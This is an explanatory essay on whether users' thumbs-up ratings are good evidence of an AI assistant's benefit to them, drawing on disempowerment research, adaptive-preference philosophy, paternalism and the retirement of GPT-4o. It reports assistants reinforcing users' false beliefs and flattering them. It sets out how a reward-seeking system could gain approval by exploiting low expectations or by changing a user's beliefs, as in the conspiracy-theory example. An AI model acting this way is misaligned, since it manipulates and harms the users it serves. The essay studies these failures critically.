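Approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs. This is the clearest failure of ratings in the study, because people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. Some users decided that they were victims of coordinated surveillance, thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and ended relationships because of that belief. A thumbs up from such a user may be sincere, but it can't be used to detect that the belief is false.

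Approval was well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the regret these users often expressed. But they also used regret as one of the main signs for identifying these cases, which makes the low ratings less informative than they look. Users who wrote "you made me do stupid things" would be expected to give a thumbs down.

The study could also find such cases only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation. If Nora gives a draft a thumbs up, sends it, loses her relationship with her sister and never reopens the conversation, she would appear in the data as a satisfied user. The finding fits the earlier evidence that ratings improve once people have seen what followed from an answer, but it covers only people who came back to the conversation.

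The higher approval for conversations with disempowerment potential also has weaknesses as evidence. Users rated whole conversations, so someone who got both a moral verdict and help with spelling might have been grateful for the spelling. People also chose whether to rate, and they may do so mainly when an answer is unusually good or bad. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and they might have preferred an assistant that helped them think.

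Timing may explain some of the difference. Approval of all interactions rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common over that period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when overall approval was higher. Sharma and colleagues don't know why these conversations became more common. Claude may have changed, users may have become more comfortable talking about their problems, or different people may have started giving feedback.

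The study found little sign in users' ratings that disempowerment usually put them off at the time, but it doesn't show that users prefer to be disempowered.

### What a reward model preferred

Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message created an opening for disempowerment, for example by asking to be told what to do.
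2. A smaller model, under instructions to validate users and give them orders, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often drew disempowering answers.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 new answers to each of the 360, this time without those instructions, and Opus judged which ones supported disempowerment.
4. The researchers picked the answer that the reward model scored highest, from larger and larger batches, and checked whether the share of disempowering answers changed.

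For comparison, one artificial selector always avoided disempowering answers and another always chose them. Selecting answers by the standard model's score did not clearly raise or lower the share that were disempowering.

This is better than the ratings from users would suggest. A developer who trained on raw approval might expect more disempowerment, but this reward model didn't encourage it, though it didn't discourage it either. Picking the best of 32 answers is also much milder than full training, so a weak preference that made no visible difference here could still matter after many rounds of training. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the result doesn't show what happens in ordinary conversations.

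The judging was also noisy. Opus sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. It also sometimes gave different labels to answers with the same advice because one added something like "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues conclude that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured, but random errors could also hide a real preference.

One of the published examples shows why the labels are hard to get right. A parent asks, during a toddler's tantrum, whether to allow another ten minutes of television. Both answers recommend sticking to the limit and suggest what to tell the child, but the second also says that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going. The reward model gave the first answer a score of 1.25 and the second 0.56, and Opus labeled only the first as disempowering. It is far from obvious that the second answer leaves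 the parent with more autonomy.

### When handing over a decision is one's own choice

People defer to others all the time, often for good reasons. Few people think a patient loses her autonomy by taking the pills her doctor recommends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who follows advice still has to judge that she should follow it. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. A defender of ratings could therefore say that a user exercises her autonomy both when she defers and when she later approves.

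This reply also applies to another of the published examples. It is one in the afternoon, and a user who hasn't eaten has a report due at five, unanswered emails and laundry to do. They ask the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat immediately and then work on the report for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user and asks what sounds more doable. The reward model gave the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14, and Opus labelled the first disempowering.

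The label seems wrong here. The user already wants to eat and finish the report, and has only let the assistant decide which to do first. Being too tired to choose well is a sensible reason to let someone else choose, and recognizing this shows good judgement. The user can ignore the answer without losing anything, and will probably be just as happy tomorrow to have asked. Under any of the main accounts of autonomy, a thumbs up would be the user's own judgement. One given in the evening would also be decent evidence that the answer helped.

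Suppose Nora decided in the spring to deal with her sister without help, and has told the assistant so several times. She still asks it before every text, and panics when she reaches her message limit. When it answers, she is relieved and gives it a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues found users who, like Nora, kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. Some asked about things as minor as whether to shower or eat first.

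The importance of the decision, then, doesn't matter. Nora resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict because she doesn't want to be ruled by her wish to ask. She has also lost the self-trust that relational accounts require. She asked voluntarily in the sense that nobody forced her, but her thumbs up mostly reflects her relief at getting an answer.

The case is harder to judge if Nora is entirely content to defer. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1973, when Thomas Hill described the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests, when she has any, as less important than his. She is glad and proud to do so. Garnett argues that no modern theory of the authentic self can rule out that her deference comes from her deepest self. His solution is that she may choose this life autonomously, even though it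 has less autonomy in it.

Garnett is concerned with people who treat someone else's desires as strong reasons to act, whatever those desires are. He distinguishes this from deferring to experts, and thinks it makes them less autonomous because another person then rules them. An assistant may have no desires for Nora to serve, so his argument may not apply directly to her. But his distinction between choosing to defer and the choices that follow helps interpret her ratings.

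If Nora is content, her thumbs up may well reflect her own judgment about relying on the assistant, but she no longer judges for herself whether to send the message. Her trust could still be useful evidence for a developer if it came from checking how earlier advice turned out, as a patient might trust a doctor whose last five recommendations worked. The developer would have to ask her about those results, though, because each new thumbs up only shows that she trusts the assistant.

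## Desires shaped by society and by the assistant

Nora may be content to let the assistant settle her quarrels because she has got used to it. People also adapt their wants to much worse conditions. Someone who wants little because they have had little can be easy to please, and their ratings will reflect that.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) uses the story against the view that a society should aim to give people what they want. By that standard, the fox would lose nothing if someone shut him out of the vineyard, because he doesn't want grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

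The fox in the fable falsely believes that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and tasting them would correct him. A fox who has simply lost his taste for grapes is a harder case for theories that tie welfare to informed desires, because he has no false belief to correct.

Elster sees two problems with satisfying such a fox. If the fox's desires adapted completely, anything one did would satisfy him, so his desires couldn't help anyone decide what to do. It also seems plain that he would have been better off with the grapes than content without them. Elster objects less to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Buddhist might, than to desires changing without a person noticing. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes this as the objection that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, and treats Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's objection separately.

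Sen and Nussbaum worry that people adapt to deprivation in ways that hide it. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows had probably learned to expect little and not to complain, and Sen didn't conclude that they were healthier.

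Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and weren't angry about it, because they knew no other way to live. After they learned about their situation through a government programme, they became much more discontented. A satisfaction survey would have made the programme look like a failure. Sen and Nussbaum therefore prefer to ask what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can eat properly and move about safely.

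### When adapting is reasonable

Changing one's desires to fit one's options can also be sensible. If a dancer ruins her knee at 24 and comes to love teaching, it would be strange to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates good ones from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection.

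It is hard to say how much thought should go into an endorsement. Requiring full information would be too demanding, but if a moment's approval were enough, people could endorse almost anything. Someone who has learned to expect little may also have learned to approve of expecting little, and Nora might similarly approve of relying on the assistant because it told her to.

H. E. Baber argues that many of the people in the standard examples of adapted desires haven't adapted their desires at all. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she has no income of her own prefers housing with violence to safety with destitution, but she would take safety and housing together if anyone offered them. On this reading, her choice is reasonable and nothing is wrong with her desires. She is badly off because she can't get what she wants, which a desire theorist can readily accept.

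Serene Khader's account is more selective. She thinks a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. She doesn't assume that such people lack autonomy or that their other desires are suspect. A woman may think girls don't need school and still be an excellent judge of how to run her farm. But Khader has to say what basic flourishing includes, and she hopes people from different cultures can agree on a minimal account by discussing it.

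All desires have social causes. Upbringing led Nora to want to keep her family together and the widows to keep quiet about their health. A critic who dismisses the widows' answers because society shaped them would also have to dismiss Nora's love of her family. The critic must therefore say which causes discredit a desire, and the accounts above disagree about this. A farmer's son who never considered any other life passes Khader's test because farming is compatible with flourishing, and he passes Bruckner's if he endorses his choice. A woman who is content never to have learned to read might pass Bruckner's test but fail Khader's.

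Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Choosing between them therefore takes a view about which changes are legitimate, not just more information.

### Low expectations and high ratings

Adaptation can distort ratings even when everyone answers sincerely. Suppose answers range in quality from 0 to 10, and people score each one by its quality minus the quality they expected. Ines has had back pain for years and is used to doctors who hurry her out, so she expects a 3. The assistant gives her an answer of quality 5, which suggests two stretches and a painkiller. Paul is used to good care and expects an 8. He gets an answer of quality 7, which also lists the symptoms that need a scan and explains how to ask for one. Ines's score is 5 − 3 = +2, and Paul's is 7 − 8 =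 −1. A developer who pools these scores and trains on them will teach the assistant to give the worse answer.

If Ines would otherwise have had advice worth 3, her high score is accurate evidence that the answer was good for her. Paul's low score may also be accurate, if his own doctor would have told him more. The developer's mistake is to compare Ines's gain, measured from 3, with Paul's loss, measured from 8.

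Showing both answers to both people fixes this. Ines then gives scores of +2 and +4, Paul gives −3 and −1, and both rate the better answer 2 points higher. Side-by-side comparisons work for the same reason, since each person's expectations cancel out. Thumbs ratings don't work, because if people press thumbs up whenever an answer exceeds their expectations, Ines approves of both answers and Paul of neither, so each answer gets 50% approval. Worse, if the assistant can tell from the conversation that Ines expects little, it can get her thumbs up with an answer worth 4 as easily as with one worth 7.

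Comparisons also fail if Ines's values have changed along with her expectations. If she has come to think that asking for a scan is making a fuss, she may pick the worse answer even when she sees both. Her choice won't show whether she no longer wants a scan or still wants one but doubts she could get it, which is the difference Baber cares about.

Expectations also change. If the assistant's answers to Ines improve from 5 to 7 and she comes to expect 7 instead of 3, her score falls from +2 to 0 even though she is getting better advice. An assistant that tells her little can be done for most back problems might instead lower her expectations from 3 to 1, and then an answer worth 5 scores +4 instead of +2.

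### Paying to stay and paying to leave

Other people can also affect what someone chooses without changing what they value. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They used a procedure with real payments that gave more than 1,000 US college students a reason to state their true valuations.

The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. They then asked the same question on the assumption that the other participating students at the university had also received an offer of money to quit. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to have all the participating students quit together, including the student who was answering. These are the average answers from people who used the apps:

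| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when the others have also had an offer to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row shows the usual measure of a product's worth to its users, and by that measure TikTok benefits them a lot. But 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to quit. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the average payment for everyone to quit TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use the app are included.

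The harm of being left out could explain these figures. For the average user, using TikTok along with everyone else is $24 worse than being on a campus without it, and quitting alone is another $55 worse. Being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is therefore $79 worse than having no TikTok at all, and people stay to avoid that. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason given for using it.

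The sample was young and self-selected. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that the collective deactivation would happen at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely valued the apps even less. Bursztyn and colleagues also ran the experiment with map apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students valued the maps less if everyone gave them up together, but still wanted to keep them.

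The value of rival apps seems to depend on other people in the same way. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left it.

People can be caught in such a trap without having adapted desires or false beliefs. Suppose forty people apply for a job and thirty-nine have an assistant polish their cover letters. The last applicant does the same and rightly gives the result a thumbs up, because a plain letter would now look careless. All forty might still prefer that nobody used an assistant, since the letters have become interchangeable and the employer has stopped reading them. Her thumbs up is good evidence that the letter helped her, given what the others did, but it is not evidence that applicants are better off for having assistants. Help with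 renaming holiday photos is probably more like a map app, because it is about as useful however many other people have it.

### Which Bob should judge

An assistant can also change what its users want. In the month-long trial of warm and cold assistants, people who had used a warm one became more interested in AI companionship. A developer who trains on their later ratings is training on desires that the assistant helped to create.

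Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes an action a in a state of the world s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function gives a number for how good that was. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward and the change from one moment to the next become:

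Reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Probability of what comes next = P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same event can now be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. Because θ′ depends on a, the system's action helps determine how the person will judge its later actions.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone. Bob as he is now values being shown them at −100. Bob the believer values it at +100. If leaving the present Bob alone is worth 0, three rounds work out like this:

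| Whose judgement counts | Showing him conspiracy theories | Leaving him alone | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before any change | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Turns him into a believer |
| Bob at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 | Turns him into a believer |
| Both Bobs, who must agree | The present Bob objects | Always allowed | Leaves him alone |

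Judging each round by Bob's desires at the time favours changing him, even though it may seem fair, because the loss comes once and the gain comes in every later round. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one permanent change of mind. A system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if it raises the average reward per round.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to use it than a far-sighted one.

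Always letting the earlier self decide, as the table might suggest, fails in other cases. Carroll and colleagues borrow one from Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system that served his earlier self would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. They also imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot keeps serving the preferences he had at the start, it will encourage those habits even after he might have begun to question them.

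The figures in the table can't establish whether the earlier or the later self is right. They could all be the same if the example were piano lessons, which a child hates at first and is later glad of, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would then side with the later self.

According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary RLHF comes close to letting the later self judge, because people compare answers after reading them. By then the answers have affected the rater. If the approving answer made Nora angrier, she was already angrier when she picked it. A hindsight rating gives the assistant even more time to change the rater.

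Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that lets a system act only if none of the selves a person might become would rather it had done nothing. This rules out harm by any self's standards, but very often it leaves the system unable to act at all. An assistant that followed it couldn't teach Ines to expect more from her doctors if the present Ines would rather not make a fuss. They compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or permits too little to be useful. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show how each standard can fail but not how often it would with a real assistant.

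### How much may an assistant change someone?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. They divide preferences into layers. Nora has a passing want (to hurt her sister), a practical goal (to get an apology), a sense of who she is (the daughter who stands up for her father) and values such as loyalty. In their proposal, the assistant pursues its best estimate of her well-being within five constraints:

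1. It shouldn't set the layers against each other, for example by feeding her wish to hurt her sister at the expense of her loyalty to her family.
2. At the end of the period, she should still endorse how things went.
3. It may change her preferences only so far and so fast.
4. It shouldn't worsen factual errors that her preferences rest on, and may help to correct them.
5. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

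The constraint on how far preferences may change compares two versions of Nora. One uses the assistant, and the other lives under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences that each would be expected to have at time t, the constraint is

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

A large change exceeds the limit δ even if it is brief, and a small change that stays below δ can still exceed the limit B if it lasts long enough.

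The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. The second relies on the later Nora's judgment, so an assistant could satisfy it by persuading her that everything had gone well, but persuasion on that scale would probably violate the third or fourth. Using these constraints together is better than trusting a single version of Nora.

The third constraint, however, would also count against an assistant that gradually taught Ines to expect 8, because this would move her preferences far from the baseline of minimal intervention, under which she would go on expecting 3. Kanwal and Tran concede this, and say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where existing preferences reflect things like discrimination or addiction. The fourth constraint helps if Ines has false beliefs about what her clinic offers, but not if she knows what it offers and feels that it is for other people.

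The proposal is a mathematical sketch, with no experiment and no values for δ and B. It also assumes the developer can estimate the user's well-being. If that estimate comes from ratings, all the earlier doubts about ratings apply to it.

### Asking people for their reasons

A developer could collect richer information than preferences alone. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a bare preference mixes a person's values with addiction, passing fads and social pressure, with no way to separate them. For example, preference data doesn't show whether someone puts a career before relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others.

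Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve this, in their view. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. People also tend to write slogans when asked for their values, which may show only which side they are on.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which put some structure on what can count as a value and how values support one another. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what can be a sentence without choosing what anyone says. Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and others. It has two stages:

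- A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, and keeps the considerations that matter to them for more than their usefulness. People who at first wanted to tell the girl not to do it because of the Bible turned out to care about things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more experience of life.
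- People then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser about that kind of situation. The judgements link the values into a graph, and the values that people consider wisest can guide the assistant's answers.

In the interview, Nora might say she picked the approving answer because she was thinking about whether anyone would stand up for her father. She might add that she also cares whether her sister could still come back. Her click shows neither value, and the second favours the answer she rejected.

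In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won, which is impressive for a question about abortion. But people can find a process fair without benefiting from the advice it produces.

Society shapes values too. The interview can filter out slogans and aims that are merely means to something else, but not sincere values that people acquired in bad conditions. Ines might say that she considers whether she is taking up time that a sicker person needs. This value is real and rather admirable, but she may hold it partly because doctors have spent years making her feel like a nuisance. The people who judge which values are wiser grew up in the same society and may agree with her.

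The interviewer can influence the answers too. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long dialogue with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Their warning is about other methods, but it applies just as much to an interview by a language model.

The most useful part of the proposal may be its idea that one value can improve on an earlier one by correcting an error or omission in it. Ines's concern for sicker patients leaves out that she is a patient too. A critic can point this out without tracing where her concern came from, so it matters less that every value has a social cause. People can still disagree about what counts as an omission, but they can do so openly, and Ines can take part.

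Thick models are still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues accept, and few users will sit through an interview about their back pain. Even a single follow-up question would help. If Ines gives the answer worth 5 a thumbs up and, when asked why, says it is more than any doctor has told her, the developer can see that she is comparing it with very poor care. The developer can then show her the answer worth 7 before asking again.

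## Paternalism and the case for overruling ratings

Suppose Ines sees both answers about her back and still prefers the one that doesn't mention a scan. The developer has good evidence that the fuller answer is better for people like her, so it trains the assistant to give that answer. The developer may be right about her welfare and still have wronged her, because most people think they are entitled to run their own lives even when they do it badly.

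Paternalism is interference with a person's choices or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good. If an assistant refuses to help Nora find out where her sister is staying, it does so to protect the sister, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. Dropping a feature because it costs too much isn't paternalistic either, however much people miss it. And if Nora told the assistant last week not to help her write to her family after ten at night, turning her down at midnight isn't paternalistic, because she consented to it.

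The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists would interfere only if a choice isn't voluntary enough, for example because the person is misinformed, delirious or very drunk, or for just long enough to check whether it's voluntary. Hard paternalists would also stop a competent adult who knows what they are doing. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill would let a passer-by pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows about the danger, Mill would let him decide whether to risk it.

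A soft paternalist could therefore have the assistant ask Nora at midnight whether she wants to leave the message until morning. If she comes back calm and rested and still wants help with it, only a hard paternalist would have the assistant refuse for her sake.

### Why Mill would leave Nora alone

Mill argued that people know their own interests best. Nora has known her sister for decades, and she cares more than any developer does about how the quarrel ends. An outsider who interferes has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. This is a good argument against refusing to help Nora, but a poor one when the user doesn't know the relevant facts, as with Ines's back or a mole that has changed shape. A developer might also know something about quarrels that Nora doesn't, such as how a thousand similar messages turned out, but only if it had followed up with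 those users. Even if ratings are a poor guide to welfare, the developer may not have a better one.

Mill's other argument rests on his view that a life goes better partly because the person runs it. People also develop judgement by using it, so Nora would lose something if a developer settled her quarrels, even if the developer was always right. An assistant trained on approval can cause the same loss by telling her she is right before she has thought about the quarrel. Mill's argument favours an assistant that gives Nora reasons and leaves the decision to her, whether or not she rates it highly.

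### Better off "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a milder kind of paternalism. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it can put fruit there and still leave cake within reach for anyone who wants it. Their standard is that such arrangements should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This seems to free the developer from having to decide what is good for Nora. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appealed to a similar idea when he wrote that treating adults like adults would sometimes include pushing back on users "to ensure they are getting what they really want" (reposted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

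Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that there may be nothing that people really want in this sense. Economists who correct people's choices tend to imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences get distorted before they become choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden consider a cafeteria customer with perfect information, attention and self-control. He might still want the cake when it is in front of him and the fruit when it isn't. It is not a mistake for his desire to depend on what he sees, so there is no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

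If Nora prefers the approving answer at midnight and the cautious one at breakfast, she may be like this customer. A developer that claims to serve what she really wants has then chosen one of her preferences over the other. The objection has less force when a factual mistake explains the choice. Shoppers who bought a television because a chatbot falsely described it as 8K were worse off by their own standards, which is clear without a theory of their inner preferences. The same is true of the man who gives up drinking, if he would have preferred to have stopped whether he stopped or kept drinking.

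### Refusing, setting a default and training a behaviour away

A developer that thinks approving answers are bad for Nora could act on this in several ways, most obviously by having the assistant refuse to draft her message. Refusing interferes with one choice by one person, and it may insult her by implying that she can't be trusted with her own family. But she knows about the refusal and can write the message herself in two minutes. The developer can also make refusals depend on her condition, and so limit them to cases that a soft paternalist would accept.

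A default interferes much less. The assistant might ask a user what she hopes will happen before it drafts an angry message, unless she has turned that question off. The developer can't avoid choosing a default, because the assistant has to respond in some way, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level.

If the developer trains the approving behaviour away, Nora gets cooler answers and may not know that warmer ones were possible. The assistant still doesn't refuse any requests, and no one has overridden a choice of hers, but the change affects every user, whatever their condition, and she can't switch it off.

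People seem to care a good deal about how a paternalist intervenes. NHH's *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences* describes an experiment in which participants could intervene in another person's risky choice. Over 85% gave information, but only about a third removed the risky option. The column calls removal "hard" paternalism because of the method used, whereas Feinberg's use of the term depends on the kind of choice being overruled.

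A defender of training could argue that discounting pooled ratings doesn't override anyone's choices. If the developer ignores Nora's click, she loses nothing she chose, because she never chose how the assistant would answer her next question or anyone else's.

A developer doesn't owe users an explanation for how it weights their ratings, but an update can still take away something they valued. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every evening because of its gentle, approving manner, and an update removes that manner. His rating clicks weren't votes to keep it, but he did choose to come back each night. The developer owes him an explanation for taking away something he relied on, and a better one if he has no substitute.

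### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

The best-known case of such a loss is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and OpenAI first withdrew it when launching GPT-5.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could still choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o | Very few users |
| August 12, 2025 | Finished restoring it to the menu of models | Paying users |
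| September 27, 2025 | Confirmed that sensitive or emotional chats could switch to another model | Paying users, subject to those switches |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced its retirement | Paying users, for 15 more days |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired it from ordinary chats | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, only inside custom versions of ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Ended that exception | Nobody |

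OpenAI quickly reversed the first withdrawal. Willison (2025) records Altman's message on Reddit that OpenAI had heard the complaints and would bring the model back for Plus subscribers while watching how many used it. A few days later, Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

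In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o in the week or so after the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or a comfort, and about 13% described depending on it for things like creative work. Users also objected to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" That comparison is close to a textbook complaint about paternalism, and it appeared within days of Altman's remark about what users really want.

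A larger study found similar reasons over a longer period. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship; 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers; 29% mentioned users' rights; and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. A language model sorted the posts, and a post could count towards two reasons. Everyone in both studies had joined a campaign, so neither study shows how ordinary users felt, but both show that many of the protesters wanted more than a pleasant tone.

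When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said that newer models had improved in personality and creativity, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring the model would let it concentrate on the models most people used. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in To Vima, says that officials also told internal meetings they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

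The 0.1% is weak evidence that few people valued the model. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

After the retirement, users could still choose a friendlier style for newer models and adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that GPT-4o remained available through the API, which programmers use to build their own software. But Wu points out that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's. The newest remaining fixed version was from November 2024, so even a user who could program might not have got back the model they knew.

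### Was the retirement paternalistic?

Judged by OpenAI's public reasons, withdrawing the model wasn't paternalistic, because a company that stops making an unpopular product isn't interfering with anyone for their own good. The internal reasons made it partly paternalistic, at least towards users whom OpenAI thought the model was harming. The clearest case of paternalism is the switching of emotional conversations, where the system replaced the model a user had picked with another, presumably to protect them. Some of those users were in a state that would worry a soft paternalist, but a man who talks about his father's funeral is also having an emotional conversation, and he may be competent to choose for himself.

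Users' accounts of the model's effects differ widely. The *Journal* report describes a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. It also reports that a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. A support group says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. These reports come from people who have lived with the results, so they are better evidence than clicks. But people with dramatic stories are the most likely to tell them, and nobody knows how many users the model helped or harmed.

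Competent users whom GPT-4o was helping lost the model for other people's safety, not for their own good, much as a regulator may withdraw a medicine that helps most patients and badly injures a few. If a model had 400,000 users and seriously harmed one in 2,000, to use invented numbers, withdrawing it would protect 200 people and take it away from the other 399,800. That could well be justified if the harm is a psychotic breakdown and the others lose a conversational style. It is harder to justify if the developer could have protected the 200 by other means.

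OpenAI had tried other means, including the switching, and its officials reportedly still found the harm hard to contain. That difficulty is the best argument for the retirement, but OpenAI left it out of its announcement, so users had to argue with a claim about how many people used the model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Both companies publish guidelines on how their assistants should treat users. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to have. They want Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but also to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way.

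Askell and colleagues accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Relying on an assistant for code is fine for someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but not necessarily for someone who has said they want to improve. Nora told her assistant in the spring that she wanted to deal with her sister without help, so by this standard it shouldn't simply keep supplying verdicts. The standard is harder to apply if she has since become content to rely on the assistant, because a year of its answers may have shaped what she would endorse.

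To avoid imposing one idea of a good life, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. These are platitudes in Hausman's sense, and they have the same weakness. Agreeing with Nora may be flattery, and telling her to calm down may be moralizing.

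OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts, respecting users' freedom and behaving safely. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 version, puts more emphasis on the user's own decisions. It says models should help users "make their own best decisions", avoid steering them with an agenda, and give critical feedback when appropriate. Users can customize the assistant within limits OpenAI sets. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

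Anthropic and OpenAI differ mostly in emphasis. Anthropic leaves more to the assistant's judgement about what is good for a user, while OpenAI talks more about helping users pursue their own goals. Either approach would rule out flattering Nora and allow the assistant to suggest waiting until morning. But OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so a written policy is only modest evidence of what an assistant will do.

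### What a good assistant would do

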